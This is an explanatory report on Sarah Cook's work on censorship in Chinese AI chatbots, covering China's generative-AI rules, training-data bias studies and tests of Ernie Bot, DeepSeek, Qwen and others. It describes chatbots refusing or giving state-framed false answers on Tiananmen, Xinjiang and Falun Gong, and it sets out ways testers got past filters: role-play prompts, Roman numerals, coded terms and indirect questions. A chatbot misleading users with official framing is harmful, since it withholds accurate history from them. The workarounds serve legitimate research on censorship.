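# Sarah Cook on censorship in Chinese AI chatbots, from Ernie Bot to DeepSeek

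## Who Sarah Cook is, and the rules Chinese chatbots must follow

Sarah Cook researches censorship in China. In February 2023, before the search company Baidu launched its chatbot Ernie Bot, she argued that censorship would enter Chinese chatbots through both the text they learn from and the blocks their makers add. In 2026 she wrote that the same controls remain in Chinese models when people use them abroad.

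Cook worked until 2023 at Freedom House, a US non-profit that monitors political freedom worldwide. Her profile page there, Freedom House's *Sarah Cook*, lists her as research director for China, Hong Kong and Taiwan and as director of the China Media Bulletin, a monthly digest in English and Chinese on media freedom. Her four special reports include *The Long Shadow of Chinese Censorship* (2013), on control of the media, and *The Battle for China's Spirit* (2017), on religious revival and repression under Xi Jinping, the head of the Chinese Communist Party (CCP). She had worked on religion even earlier, going twice to the United Nations Human Rights Commission in Geneva as a delegate for a group working on religious freedom in China. This background helps explain why her list of censored subjects includes Falun Gong, a spiritual practice that the Chinese government bans, as well as better-known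 ones such as the Tiananmen crackdown. She started her newsletter on 31 August 2024. In its first post, *Welcome to UnderReported China*, Cook (2024) promised her own analysis, other people's neglected research, and the names of political and religious prisoners.

### From training data to filters

A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window. To build the model, a firm collects an enormous amount of text, called training data, and trains a program to predict the next word until it can write fluently. The model learns facts from the text, along with its biases and omissions. If nearly every page about an event gives the government's version, the model will tend to give that version too.

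In a second round of training, workers called annotators write or grade sample answers, and the firm uses fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to adjust the model towards the answers they approve. Firms everywhere use this stage to make a model polite and useful, but a firm can also use it to teach the model to refuse a question. Finally, the firm can add filters around the finished model, one to check what the user types and another to check the reply before it appears. A filter may be a plain list of keywords or a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories.

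A regulator can intervene at any of these stages by forbidding certain sources, ordering firms to delete passages, setting rules for annotators, demanding filters, or testing the finished product. The important distinction for Cook's argument is between a company filter, meaning any control that a firm adds on purpose, and a bias that the model absorbs from its training data. Chinese rules blur this distinction somewhat, because when a firm deletes passages from the training data on a regulator's orders, the deletion is deliberate but the model appears simply to lack the information.

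### The draft of April 2023

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for generative AI on 11 April 2023. Baidu had shown Ernie Bot less than four weeks earlier, and Alibaba announced a rival model the day the draft came out. The China Media Bulletin covered the draft in its May issue, Freedom House's *Foreign firm crackdown, netizen outcries, artistic creativity amid censorship* (2023). Cook, by then a senior adviser, signed the issue's lead analysis, which is about political prosecutions. The item on the draft rules appeared in her bulletin without a byline, so she may not have written it.

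According to the bulletin, the draft made firms responsible for ensuring that their training data was truthful, accurate and objective, to which the writer added "per Chinese government standards". Firms would have to undergo a security assessment and make users register under their real names. If a chatbot produced something inappropriate, the firm would have three months to update its technology to prevent a repeat. Output had to agree with the core socialist values and could not incite subversion of state power. The core socialist values are twelve official values, including "democracy" and "freedom", that the CCP has promoted since 2012.

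### The Interim Measures

Seven government bodies, led by the CAC, issued the final rules in July 2023, and the rules took effect on 15 August. Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public on 31 August. AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), an English copy from an archive of AI laws, is milder than the draft in several places. Firms must now take "effective measures" to increase the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, which requires effort more than a specific result. The final text also omits the draft's three-month deadline and its clause on real names.

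The core political requirements remained. Article 4 obliges anyone who provides or uses a generative AI service to uphold the core socialist values, and it bans a list of content: incitement to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, "fake and harmful information", and anything that endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Article 22 defines three terms used in the Measures, but none from this list. A firm therefore has to guess what harms the nation's image, and Article 9 makes it liable as the producer of whatever its model writes. If illegal content appears, the firm must stop it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. Penalties range from warnings to suspension of the service, with criminal liability if the conduct amounts to a crime.

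Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources, respect copyright, and get consent where the data includes personal information. Inspectors can require providers to explain where the data came from and how annotators labelled it.

Article 17 also requires any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the regulator before launch. The phrase plainly fits a general chatbot, which millions of people use to discuss anything they like.

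Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can train an uncensored model for its own research, and as the article is worded, a firm that serves only foreign customers is also exempt. A firm that wants to offer the same model in mainland China and abroad has to comply with the Measures.

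### The technical standard

The Measures leave open how much banned content is too much. The answer came from TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, first in a draft of October 2023 and then in TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), issued on 29 February 2024. Baidu, Alibaba's cloud arm and the speech-software company iFlytek were among the drafters, together with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. iFlytek had fresh experience of the problem. Freedom House's bulletin for November 2023, *White Paper commemoration abroad, AI training rules, APEC protests* (2023), relayed a Reuters report that an iFlytek study tablet had produced an essay calling Mao Zedong "narrow-minded". (Cook had left by then; Yaqiu Wang signed that issue's analysis.)

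The standard has an appendix of 31 risks, but its best-known figure is a 5 percent limit on "illegal and unhealthy" content. A firm must sample a source before taking text from it, and may not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is such content. It must sample again after collection. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2023) also put sources that failed on a blacklist, which the final text drops. The limit also covers discrimination, breaches of privacy and copyright infringement, and a firm must still filter the banned material out of sources that pass, so the figure is not an allowance for political content, as people sometimes assume. A separate clause forbids training on any information that China's cybersecurity rules block, whatever the percentage.

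Next come the word lists and question banks. The firm must keep a keyword library, with a recommended size of at least 10,000 entries and an update every week. It must also write three sets of test questions. At least 2,000 of them should probe for all 31 risks, at least 500 more are questions the model should refuse, and another 500 are questions it should not refuse. The last set has to include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a firm cannot comply by making its chatbot fall silent whenever China comes up. The firm then tests its own work, or hires someone to do it:

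| What the firm tests | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | at least 96% free of the 31 risks |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the total | at least 98% free of them |
| Answers to the risk questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods: by hand, by keyword, by classifier | at least 90% free of them |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | at least 95% refused |
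| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 | no more than 5% refused |

These pass marks are mandatory on paper, but the size of the keyword library is not. TC260 uses the word "should" for the library's size, and a firm that doesn't meet a "should" provision can still record full compliance.

### One question before launch: 4 June 1989

The standard does not mention 4 June 1989, the date the army crushed pro-democracy protests in Beijing. A firm that expects users to ask its chatbot about that day has to work from the standard's list of risks. The headings most likely to apply are harm to the image of the state and undermining "national unity and social stability".

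The firm starts with the sources. An archive of survivors' testimony would probably exceed the 5 percent limit. A big foreign newspaper would not, since most of its pages have nothing to do with China, but the clause on blocked information could still rule it out. The firm then uses keywords, classifiers and manual spot checks to remove passages about the killings from the remaining sources. The keyword library includes the date, the usual names for the event and the coded spellings that internet users invent. These invented spellings are presumably one reason the library is updated weekly.

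Then the firm has to decide which bank the question belongs in, with little help from the standard. The model must refuse questions that "obviously induce" banned content and answer all others normally, and Chinese history is on the list of subjects it should be able to discuss. A question about how many people the soldiers killed fairly clearly belongs in the refusal bank, but a bare question about the date could go in either. The firm can train the model to decline or change the subject, or it can have the model give an answer that doesn't harm the state's image. In practice, that means official framing, a reply that repeats the government's account as fact. Either choice can pass, but a frank account of the shootings would count against the firm. A single frank answer would not be enough to fail the application, since the model may answer up to 15 of the 300 questions it ought to refuse.

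After the tests, the firm writes a report and submits it with its filing. If the firm did the assessment in-house, its legal representative, the person responsible for the whole assessment and the person responsible for the legal part must all sign the report. Under the rules, a user who enters banned material three times in a row, or five times in a day, should lose access to the service, at least temporarily.

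### Registration, and what changed in 2025 and 2026

Chinese regulators keep two lists. A firm with its own model files it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), while a firm that uses someone else's filed model in an app registers the app with a local office. By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps, according to the CAC's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). At the end of 2025 there were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The number of registered apps more than doubled in those ten months. Because these apps all run on filed models, the controls in one model can reach many products.

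The 2024 document has since become a national standard, Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, the company behind China's best-known open-weight models (models whose files anyone can download, run and alter), joined Baidu among the drafters. The standard keeps the 5 percent limit, the 90 percent pass mark and the refusal rates. It slightly loosens the requirements for the keyword library and the question banks by moving them to an appendix "for reference". Its rules on sources no longer include the clause against training on blocked information. Other rules are tighter. Test questions should now cover every language the service supports, including English, and a model that runs on a phone must carry its own keyword list and update it when the phone goes online. Enforcement is uncertain, and the standard's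 translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubt that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese firms compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

Newer rules repeat the same political language. Measures on human-like AI, such as companion chatbots, took effect on 15 July 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins, the banned content includes "illegal religious activities", "historical nihilism" (the party's term for accounts of its past that contradict its own) and anything that violates socialist core values. An earlier draft went further on training data, requiring firms to use datasets consistent with socialist core values and traditional Chinese culture. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* described this requirement as hard to turn into concrete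 steps. Also in July 2026, the CAC reopened consultation on a rewrite of its general rules for internet services. The draft puts CCP leadership and the core socialist values among its founding principles and adds a section on AI, according to the summary in Yicai's *国家网信办就《互联网信息服务管理办法（修订草案征求意见稿）》再次公开征求意见* (2026).

### The government's reasons

The Chinese government does not call any of this censorship. Article 1 of the Interim Measures lists the aims as the healthy development of generative AI, national security, the public interest and the lawful rights of citizens and organisations, and Article 3 gives development and security equal weight. Officials describe enforcement in similar terms. In September 2026 the CAC reported that authorities had removed more than 5.6 million items in a campaign against fake news, impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors. It added that the operators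 of Ernie Bot and three rival chatbots had tightened their review of training data and output, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

Outside analysts accept part of this. In *China's new AI rules*, the lawyer Zhao summarises the earlier regulations as covering content safety, algorithm governance and data protection. The Measures do include clauses against discrimination by race, faith, sex or age, limit what firms may keep of users' conversations, and require services to be more transparent. CSET's introduction to TC260's standard distinguishes risks that regulators in many countries recognise, such as algorithmic bias and leaks of personal data, from those that belong to "the tightly censored Chinese internet".

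Political risks are a minority of the 31 in the standard. Eight risks come under the core socialist values, and those include terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination, seven the rights of individuals, five commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and two the reliability of specialised services like medical advice. The rules on blocking give politics more weight. The keyword library has to cover only the core socialist values and discrimination, with a recommended 200 words for each risk in the first group and 100 for each in the second. A firm must also write questions that its chatbot will refuse, but only for these two groups.

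## Cook's 2023 argument and the experiments on training data

Cook made her argument in February 2023, when ChatGPT was less than three months old and Baidu had yet to show Ernie Bot. Her article was the lead item in that month's issue of Freedom House's China Media Bulletin, *Beijing's impact on AI-generated content, COVID-19 deaths, Alibaba "golden shares"* (2023), and the *Diplomat* also ran it on 21 February. China issued the Interim Measures five months later. Her claims about Chinese chatbots were therefore mostly predictions, and her evidence came from other kinds of software: word statistics, an image generator and a search engine.

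Cook named two ways censorship would reach a chatbot. Its training data would come mainly from inside the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites in China, and the company would apply filters. If she is right about both, a Chinese firm can't escape censorship by training its chatbot on foreign text, because it will have to filter more.

### Two encyclopedias

Her evidence on training data came from an experiment done before the chatbot boom. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China has blocked completely since 2015, with Baidu Baike, Baidu's online encyclopedia. By 2019, Baike was 16 times larger. Baidu reviews every edit before it appears, and on sensitive pages editors may cite only government outlets such as the news agency Xinhua. When Yang and Roberts tried to create a page called "June Fourth Movement",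 the site returned an error.

Yang and Roberts tested word embeddings, which are much simpler than chatbots. An embedding turns each word into a list of numbers (300 of them here), so that words used in similar contexts get similar lists. They compared two embeddings trained by the same method, one on each encyclopedia. They scored political words by their average closeness to a set of positive words minus their average closeness to a set of negative ones. They used two word lists, one from party propaganda, which treated stability and prosperity as positive and chaos and decline as negative, and the other a general dictionary of praise and criticism. The table shows the gap between the encyclopedias in standard deviations, where 0.5 counts as medium and 0.8 as large. A minus sign means Baike was less favourable than Wikipedia, and an asterisk marks a gap that could easily be chance.

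| Words about | Propaganda list | General list |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom | −0.62 | 0.06* |
| Democracy | −0.50 | −0.56 |
| Elections | −0.27* | −0.33 |
| Surveillance | 0.09* | 0.73 |
| The CCP | 1.05 | 1.39 |

Dissidents were an exception. The Baike embedding placed their names closer to the negative words on the propaganda list, as expected, but not to those on the general list. Yang and Roberts suspect that Baike has too little text about these people for the embedding to learn much about them.

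They then trained programs to label Chinese news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embedding. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the programs made different errors. With the Baike embedding, all three types of program rated headlines about freedom and protest more negatively, and headlines about people the CCP admires more positively. For headlines about democracy and elections, the gap was clear in the two simpler programs but faded in the most accurate one. They found no reliable gap for headlines about surveillance or the CCP itself.

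Cook's summary slightly overstates these results. She wrote that the software trained on Baike evaluated "surveillance" and "CCP" positively, but Yang and Roberts measured only whether it was more positive than the software trained on Wikipedia. They add that they cannot separate the effect of censorship from other differences between the two sites, partly because censorship probably also influences who becomes an editor and what editors know and are willing to write. The experiment is still good evidence that software picks up the politics of its training data, but it doesn't show how strongly a chatbot would do so.

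### The image generator

Cook's example of company filters was ERNIE-ViLG, a Baidu model that generates images from written prompts. MIT Technology Review's *There's no Tiananmen Square in the new Chinese image-making AI* (2022) reported that, in a test, the public demo blocked prompts containing the names of Xi Jinping or Mao Zedong, the word "revolution", or "climb walls", which is slang for getting around the Great Firewall. It allowed "democracy" and "government" but blocked "democracy Middle East" and "British government".

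Cook reasoned that because Baidu said it had trained the model on global content, the gaps could not have come from the data, so the developers must have added them. Baidu's technical papers cast doubt on this premise. In *ERNIE-ViLG*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2021) list the sources of the model's 145 million pairs of images and captions. Chinese webpages supplied 70 million, Baidu's own image search supplied about 60 million, and the remaining 15 million came from two public datasets whose captions Baidu translated into Chinese. Roughly nine-tenths of the material was therefore Chinese. Cook's description fits the next version better. In *ERNIE-ViLG 2.0*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe 170 million pairs from English datasets and internal Chinese ones, without giving the proportions. However, that paper dates from October 2022, after the magazine's test.

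Her conclusion still holds, but for a simpler reason. When the demo refused a prompt, it displayed the message "Sensitive words found. Please enter again", which means that somebody had written a list of such words. A model that had never seen Tiananmen Square would have drawn a different square instead of returning an error. Baidu soon replaced the message with a vaguer one about "relevant rules". The demo cannot show whether the training data had gaps too. If the filter stops a prompt before the model receives it, as the message suggests, nobody outside Baidu can see what the model would have drawn.

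### What Cook expected of Ernie Bot

Cook predicted that Ernie Bot would give censored answers, because Baidu already censored its search engine and its image generator. This was a fairly safe prediction, since the founder of ChatYuan, a small chatbot inside the messaging app WeChat, had already told reporters that it would "filter certain keywords". By late March, Freedom House's bulletin had cited a *Wall Street Journal* test in which several Chinese chatbots refused questions about Xi.

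She also thought that censorship might come to differ visibly from firm to firm, since each Chinese internet company keeps its own blacklist. As a small example, one of the names ERNIE-ViLG refused was Robin Li, Baidu's founder and chief executive, and it is very unlikely that a government directive required this.

Her third forecast was that the chatbot's censorship would sometimes fail. Reports said that Baidu had trained Ernie Bot on global data, and Cook suggested that users exploit this by asking it to speak as someone else. They could ask it to discuss democracy as Liu Xiaobo, the late Nobel Peace Prize winner, or to describe Xi from the viewpoint of his fallen rival Bo Xilai. She had seen researchers get propaganda out of ChatGPT by asking it to write as a CCP official, and her suggestion used the same method to get around censorship. This forecast depends on the training data more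 than the other two, since a model trained without dissidents' writing will struggle to imitate them. Cook also asked what penalties would follow if the censorship failed. The Interim Measures later made the firm liable, which partly answered her question.

### Bing, and the question about foreign models

Cook then asked whether foreign AI would also lean towards the CCP, but she did not settle the question. China has more internet users than any other country, and its censors shape a large share of the Chinese text online. A model trained on everything available in Chinese might end up with a bias its developers never intended.

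Her closest evidence was about Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Citizen Lab's *Bada Bing, Bada Boom* (2022) describes tests that the Toronto research group ran in December 2021 on the suggestions Bing offers as a user types. The researchers took names from well-read Wikipedia pages and looked for those that Bing users searched for but Bing never suggested. With Bing set to the United States and English, they found 32 such names in Chinese characters, 30 of which belonged to people who are politically sensitive in China. In a random sample of 120 names that Bing did suggest, only 11 were sensitive. Most of the missing names in Latin letters were related to pornography, but Xi Jinping and Liu Xiaobo were missing too. The group later tried all 366 dates in the year, and "june fourth" was the only one for which the US version offered no suggestions.

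Bing is weak evidence about training data, though. Citizen Lab suspects that Bing fetches its suggestions normally and then deletes those that match a pattern. Typing "xi jinping" produced nothing, while "xi jinping's" produced suggestions. That looks like a company filter, perhaps one meant for China, that had spread to North America, though Citizen Lab could not establish how. Microsoft blamed a misconfiguration and said it had dealt with it, according to Cook, but some anomalies were still there in May 2022. The episode is a warning about companies that run a censored service in China alongside an uncensored one elsewhere, and it has little bearing on companies without a censored service.

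Baidu had published no moderation policy for ERNIE-ViLG, unlike the makers of its foreign rivals DALL-E and Stable Diffusion. Cook ended the article by calling for pressure on Chinese firms to disclose more, a higher standard from their international competitors, and independent tests for pro-CCP manipulation.

### One question, three kinds of text

Radio Free Asia, a US-funded broadcaster, tested ChatGPT within days. On 24 February 2023, two staff members at its fact-checking unit each asked ChatGPT 14 questions in English, in simplified Chinese (the script of mainland China) and in traditional Chinese (the script of Taiwan and Hong Kong). If censored text had shaped the model, the answers in simplified Chinese should have been closest to the official line.

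Some of ChatGPT's answers in simplified Chinese were closer to the government's account than its English ones. Radio Free Asia's *What happens when ChatGPT meets censorship?* reports that the English answers about 1989 used the word "massacre", while the simplified ones referred to "a political crisis" and gave official casualty figures. Other answers did not fit this pattern. Asked about the camps in Xinjiang, the region where China has detained Uyghurs en masse, ChatGPT hedged more in Chinese than in English, yet its simplified answers described forced labour and physical abuse in more detail than its traditional ones. On the famine of 1959–61, five of the six answers, including at least one in English, blamed natural disasters, as the government does. Freedom House's March bulletin reported only the inconsistencies and attributed them to the CCP's dominance of simplified Chinese text.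 Radio Free Asia's own conclusion was more mixed. The test could hardly support a stronger one, since it had only two answers per question in each script and no neutral questions for comparison.

NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, found that ChatGPT refused to write a news article in English claiming that Uyghurs had never been detained, but wrote one in both simplified and traditional Chinese. Censored training data would not obviously explain the result in traditional Chinese, though weaker safety training in Chinese generally might.

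Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt (2025), in *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs*, ran a far larger comparison of simplified and traditional characters, in which two prompts can have the same words and grammar and differ only in script. They asked seven American models about more than a thousand subjects, including censored keywords and political prisoners, and added 491 harmless nouns as a control. They repeated each prompt ten times. They also built a classifier to measure whether an answer was more like Baidu Baike or Chinese Wikipedia. When they prompted in Chinese, four of the seven models gave significantly more Baike-like answers in simplified characters than in traditional ones, and four gave blander answers in simplified characters.

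The paper reports signs of bias in all seven models, a generous count because it includes any significant difference in how often a model refused, in either direction. Together, the models refused more often in traditional Chinese (9,835 times) than in simplified (7,850). The differences in content are better evidence of bias, though they vary a good deal from model to model.

### State media in American models

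Yang and Roberts returned to the subject with five colleagues in *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. The paper reports six studies, most of them on China, and is the most thorough answer so far to Cook's question.

They began with text they could trace to the state: about 530,000 newspaper articles that followed government scripts, and about 200,000 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They then searched for long shared passages in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset of web pages. More than 3.1 million documents matched, which is only 1.64 percent of the total but about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3 to 24 percent. Only 12 percent of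 the matches came from known government or news sites, so blocking those sites would leave most of the copied text in the dataset.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it. They gave commercial models the first ten words of distinctive state-media phrases and asked for the next ten. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 percent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for common phrases from the Chinese web, so their training data very probably included the originals.

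The most direct evidence on cause comes from an experiment with Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta that had seen little Chinese. Waight and colleagues further trained copies of it on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same events, or on ordinary Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 percent of the time. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered, "China is a democratic country." The other state-controlled news had a smaller effect. Ordinary web pages also made the answers somewhat more favourable, so state media may not account for all of the lean in Chinese answers.

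The researchers then asked commercial models the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which had been prompted in Chinese, and they judged that one more favorable to the Chinese government 75.3 percent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, their choices split about evenly. When another AI model judged the answers, the figure was 84 percent for GPT-4o and 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, both higher than for the smaller or older model from the same company. Questions that real users had asked about Xi or the CCP gave similar results. Across 37 other countries with a language largely their own, models also tended to give answers more favorable to a government in its own language where the press was less free, though this is only a correlation.

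This supports Cook's training-data route more strongly than a test of Ernie Bot could. When a Chinese chatbot praises the CCP, an outsider can't easily tell whether the praise comes from its training data or its makers. OpenAI and Anthropic have no reason to add a filter in Beijing's favour, so the data is the most likely source of any tilt towards Beijing in their models' answers. However, the percentages count how often the Chinese answer was the more favourable of a pair, and both answers may still be critical. The Llama experiment tested the effect of adding state text, but Cook was at least as worried about what censors remove. Nobody has yet trained a model on the Chinese web with the deleted pages put back.

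Waight and colleagues believe that the influence so far has been "indirect and unintentional". The scripts went to Chinese newspapers for Chinese readers, and state outlets rarely charge for their articles, so AI companies gathering free text collect them. Independent newspapers increasingly put their articles behind paywalls, and the *New York Times* has gone to court to keep its articles out of training data. Waight and colleagues worry more about the future, because a government that knows its articles can sway foreign chatbots has a new reason to publish them.

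## What chatbots said when asked about Tiananmen, Xinjiang, Falun Gong and Xi Jinping

Cook does not appear to have published a chatbot test of her own. Her publications describe other people's tests, starting with a *Wall Street Journal* test covered in Freedom House's March 2023 bulletin. According to the bulletin, internet users jokingly called the chatbots "ChatCCP" because they refused to answer questions about Xi Jinping. Journalists, campaign groups and academics have run many more tests since. In most of the evasive replies they report, the chatbot either refuses to answer, sometimes by changing the subject or ending the chat, or uses official Chinese framing. The framing is harder to notice than a refusal because someone new to the subject may take it for an ordinary answer.

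### Xi Jinping

The *Journal*'s reporters tried four chatbots, including Gipi Talk, built by engineers in Shenzhen. Business Standard's *Is Xi Jinping a good leader?* (2023) reprinted some of Gipi Talk's replies. When the reporters asked the question in that title, the chatbot answered that it "couldn't pass a safety review". It agreed to discuss politics in general, but gave the same reply about Chinese politics and then about American politics. Baidu supplied the chatbot's moderation, so Baidu was filtering another firm's product before Ernie Bot reached the public.

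The Washington Post spent several days using Ernie Bot later that month. Even simple factual questions about Xi ended the chat, with a stock reply that the bot was an AI and still learning.

By 2025, Chinese chatbots would discuss Xi if the question was friendly enough. Zhang (2025), in *Sensitive Prompts and Cultural Contexts*, asked DeepSeek, Ernie Bot, ByteDance's Doubao and two American chatbots the same questions. DeepSeek described Xi as a visionary, and Doubao focused on his diplomacy. The Chinese chatbots also credited him with China's global rise, but they refused to explain why he was consolidating so much power or how his rule had affected free speech.

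Sometimes a reply starts to appear and then vanishes. Reporters Without Borders tested DeepSeek, Ernie and Qwen in 2025 for *Controlling information in the age of AI*, using over 100 prompts on about 30 topics. When asked to list China's Nobel laureates, DeepSeek named several scientists, but the whole text disappeared as soon as the letters "Liu" appeared, presumably for Liu Xiaobo. Its reply also disappeared when it was asked to compare Xi with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin. The model could evidently produce Liu's name, so the most likely explanation is a separate filter that checks the output. Ensafi et al. (2026) argue that firms add such blocks because training alone does not make a model reliable enough to satisfy the law.

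*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About (2025)*, by contrast, compared refusals to answer questions about politicians from many countries and found no clear tendency for Baidu's Wenxiaoyan to refuse more often about Chinese ones. That doesn't rule out a filter, since a chatbot that avoided all politicians equally would produce the same result. Gipi Talk also refused to discuss American politics.

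### Tiananmen

The chatbots mostly refuse to answer questions about 1989. When Baidu opened Ernie Bot to the public in August 2023, the news agency AFP asked it what happened in China in 1989, and it replied that it had no "relevant information". Asked about the crackdown, it replied, "Let's change the topic and start again", and it blocked a question that gave the exact date (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Two years later, all three Chinese chatbots that Zhang tested refused to describe the protests or say how many people died. DeepSeek did reply when Zhang asked about differing views of the events, but only with praise for the CCP's development goals.

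*R1dacted* (2025) sorts such replies from DeepSeek's V3 model into refusals and formulaic praise of China. Most of the refusals concerned Tiananmen. The researchers ran the model on Microsoft's cloud, so the filters on DeepSeek's own website cannot have caused these replies.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which researches Chinese media, tried to get around the blocks in 2024. He asked Spark, iFlytek's chatbot, what happened on 4 June 1989. Spark replied that it had not learned enough about the subject, and the account lost access for seven days. When he wrote the year in Roman numerals, Spark began an answer and then erased it. He got further by asking in English about the *World Economic Herald*, a liberal Shanghai newspaper that the government shut in May 1989. Spark said the paper had criticised "human rights abuses". Cook had expected this kind of leak, but Spark was unreliable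 on the history, dating the paper's closure to 1983 in one answer and 2006 in another.

Images trigger the same censorship. In *The party's AI*, a study for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) showed models 160 images on 12 sensitive topics, plus harmless images for comparison. They asked what each image meant three times in each of English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. Through Alibaba's Singapore-based service, Qwen answered fewer than 30 percent of the prompts with sensitive images, and Tiananmen was among the topics it refused most. The service returned errors about "inappropriate content". Through an American host, the same model answered 98 percent of these prompts in English, 80 percent in simplified Chinese and 65 percent in traditional Chinese. Most of the blocking therefore came from Alibaba's service, but some came from the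 model itself.

When the Chinese models did describe the Tiananmen images, they consistently avoided words such as "crackdown", and Ernie, Qwen and Zhipu AI's GLM tended to write about order and unity. Ryan and colleagues had told each model its own name and developer, which they say encouraged answers that reflected the regulations, so an ordinary user might see somewhat less caution.

### Xinjiang

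Chatbots use more official framing when asked about Xinjiang than about Tiananmen, probably because the government has a detailed public account of Xinjiang that they can repeat. Ernie Bot blocked AFP's question about how many Uyghurs China had detained. When AFP's reporters used the official name for the camps, it replied that the centres had "trained tens of thousands of people". It added that some people believed the training was compulsory, but that there was no official confirmation.

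In another press test, quoted in Language Log's *Chatbot censorship in China* (2023), Ernie Bot said it did not know how to answer "Is Xinjiang a good place?" Since the name is the only contentious part of the question, the response suggests a keyword block.

Reporters Without Borders collected longer and more hostile replies two years later. Qwen called reports of concentration camps "baseless speculation" and said the sites were vocational training centres. Ernie described investigations by journalists and human rights groups as rumours spread by "forces hostile against China".

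The *Washington Post* got a very different reply when its reporters asked the early Ernie Bot about Uyghurs forced to work in a Nike factory in Qingdao. Baidu's search engine returned pages that called the forced labour a lie, but Ernie Bot wrote that it was "so sorry that happened" and called for respect for the workers' rights and dignity. The question apparently assumed the forced labour had happened, and chatbots often accept a question's premise, so Ernie Bot may have been agreeing with the question more than drawing on knowledge of the case. Still, the reply contradicted the government, and no filter stopped it.

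### Falun Gong

The evidence on Falun Gong is thin, even though Cook has long treated it as a major target of censorship. AFP, the *Post* and Reporters Without Borders published no chatbot replies about it. The most useful test, by Ryan and colleagues, included images of Falun Gong demonstrations. These were among the images that Qwen refused most often through Alibaba's service, and GLM answered fewer than 30 percent of them through its maker's service.

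Ryan and colleagues counted words in the answers the chatbots did give. The Chinese models, especially Qwen and Ernie, used "cult" or "propaganda" more often. Google's Gemini mentioned persecution more than twice as often as any other model, including ChatGPT. But all the models mentioned forced labour and organ harvesting at similar rates. A word count also cannot distinguish a model that calls Falun Gong a cult from one that reports the government's use of the word.

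Some models have more information than they usually give. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) found that Qwen3 models often gave false answers about Falun Gong, Tiananmen and the Uyghurs, but occasionally gave correct ones.

### Differences between firms

Cook had predicted that censorship would differ from firm to firm, and in August 2025 the China Media Project found that it did. Police in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, had just beaten residents protesting the official response to a bullying case. Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot's Kimi refused to discuss the police there. DeepSeek generated a reply about the protests, which then disappeared. Ernie displayed a ready-made notice that it was inaccurate to say police had beaten people, "because police are law enforcement officers". Doubao described the bullying but suggested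 talking about something else. Internet users were writing "soy sauce", which sounds like Jiangyou, to avoid the censors. Ernie and Kimi gave some information in response to that phrase, while DeepSeek still refused.

Strictness also varied by event. Ernie and Doubao gave detailed answers about the 2023 subversion trial of Huang Xueqin and Wang Jianbing, which DeepSeek and GLM would not discuss. Kimi was very strict about Jiangyou, but it described how a driver had rammed a crowd outside a primary school, drawing on WeChat articles that are no longer online. Separate blacklists could explain these differences, but so could different training data or access to live search results.

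### Pan and Xu's 145 questions

A single reply shows only that a chatbot can produce it, because models generate text partly at random and may refuse a question once and answer it the next time. Even a consistent refusal may not be about China. Alibaba's service refused about 15 percent of one set of control images, mostly protests in other countries such as Black Lives Matter marches. To measure political censorship, testers need to repeat each question, include less sensitive questions for comparison, and put the same questions to models made outside China.

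Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to nine models, asking each in 100 separate conversations. They drew the questions from events that censors had removed from social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. They classed 30 as less sensitive because official accounts are easy to find. They counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it lacked the key facts. For a question about Gao Yu, for example, these were that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

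The table gives the results for questions in Chinese. Pan and Xu did not score Llama 2 for accuracy, because it sometimes answered in English.

| Model | Year | Refused | Completely inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China) | 2023 | 60.2% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek (China) | 2025 | 36.5% | about 22% |
| Ernie Bot (China) | 2023 | 32.0% | 17.7% |
| ChatGLM (China) | 2023 | 9.9% | 8.6% |
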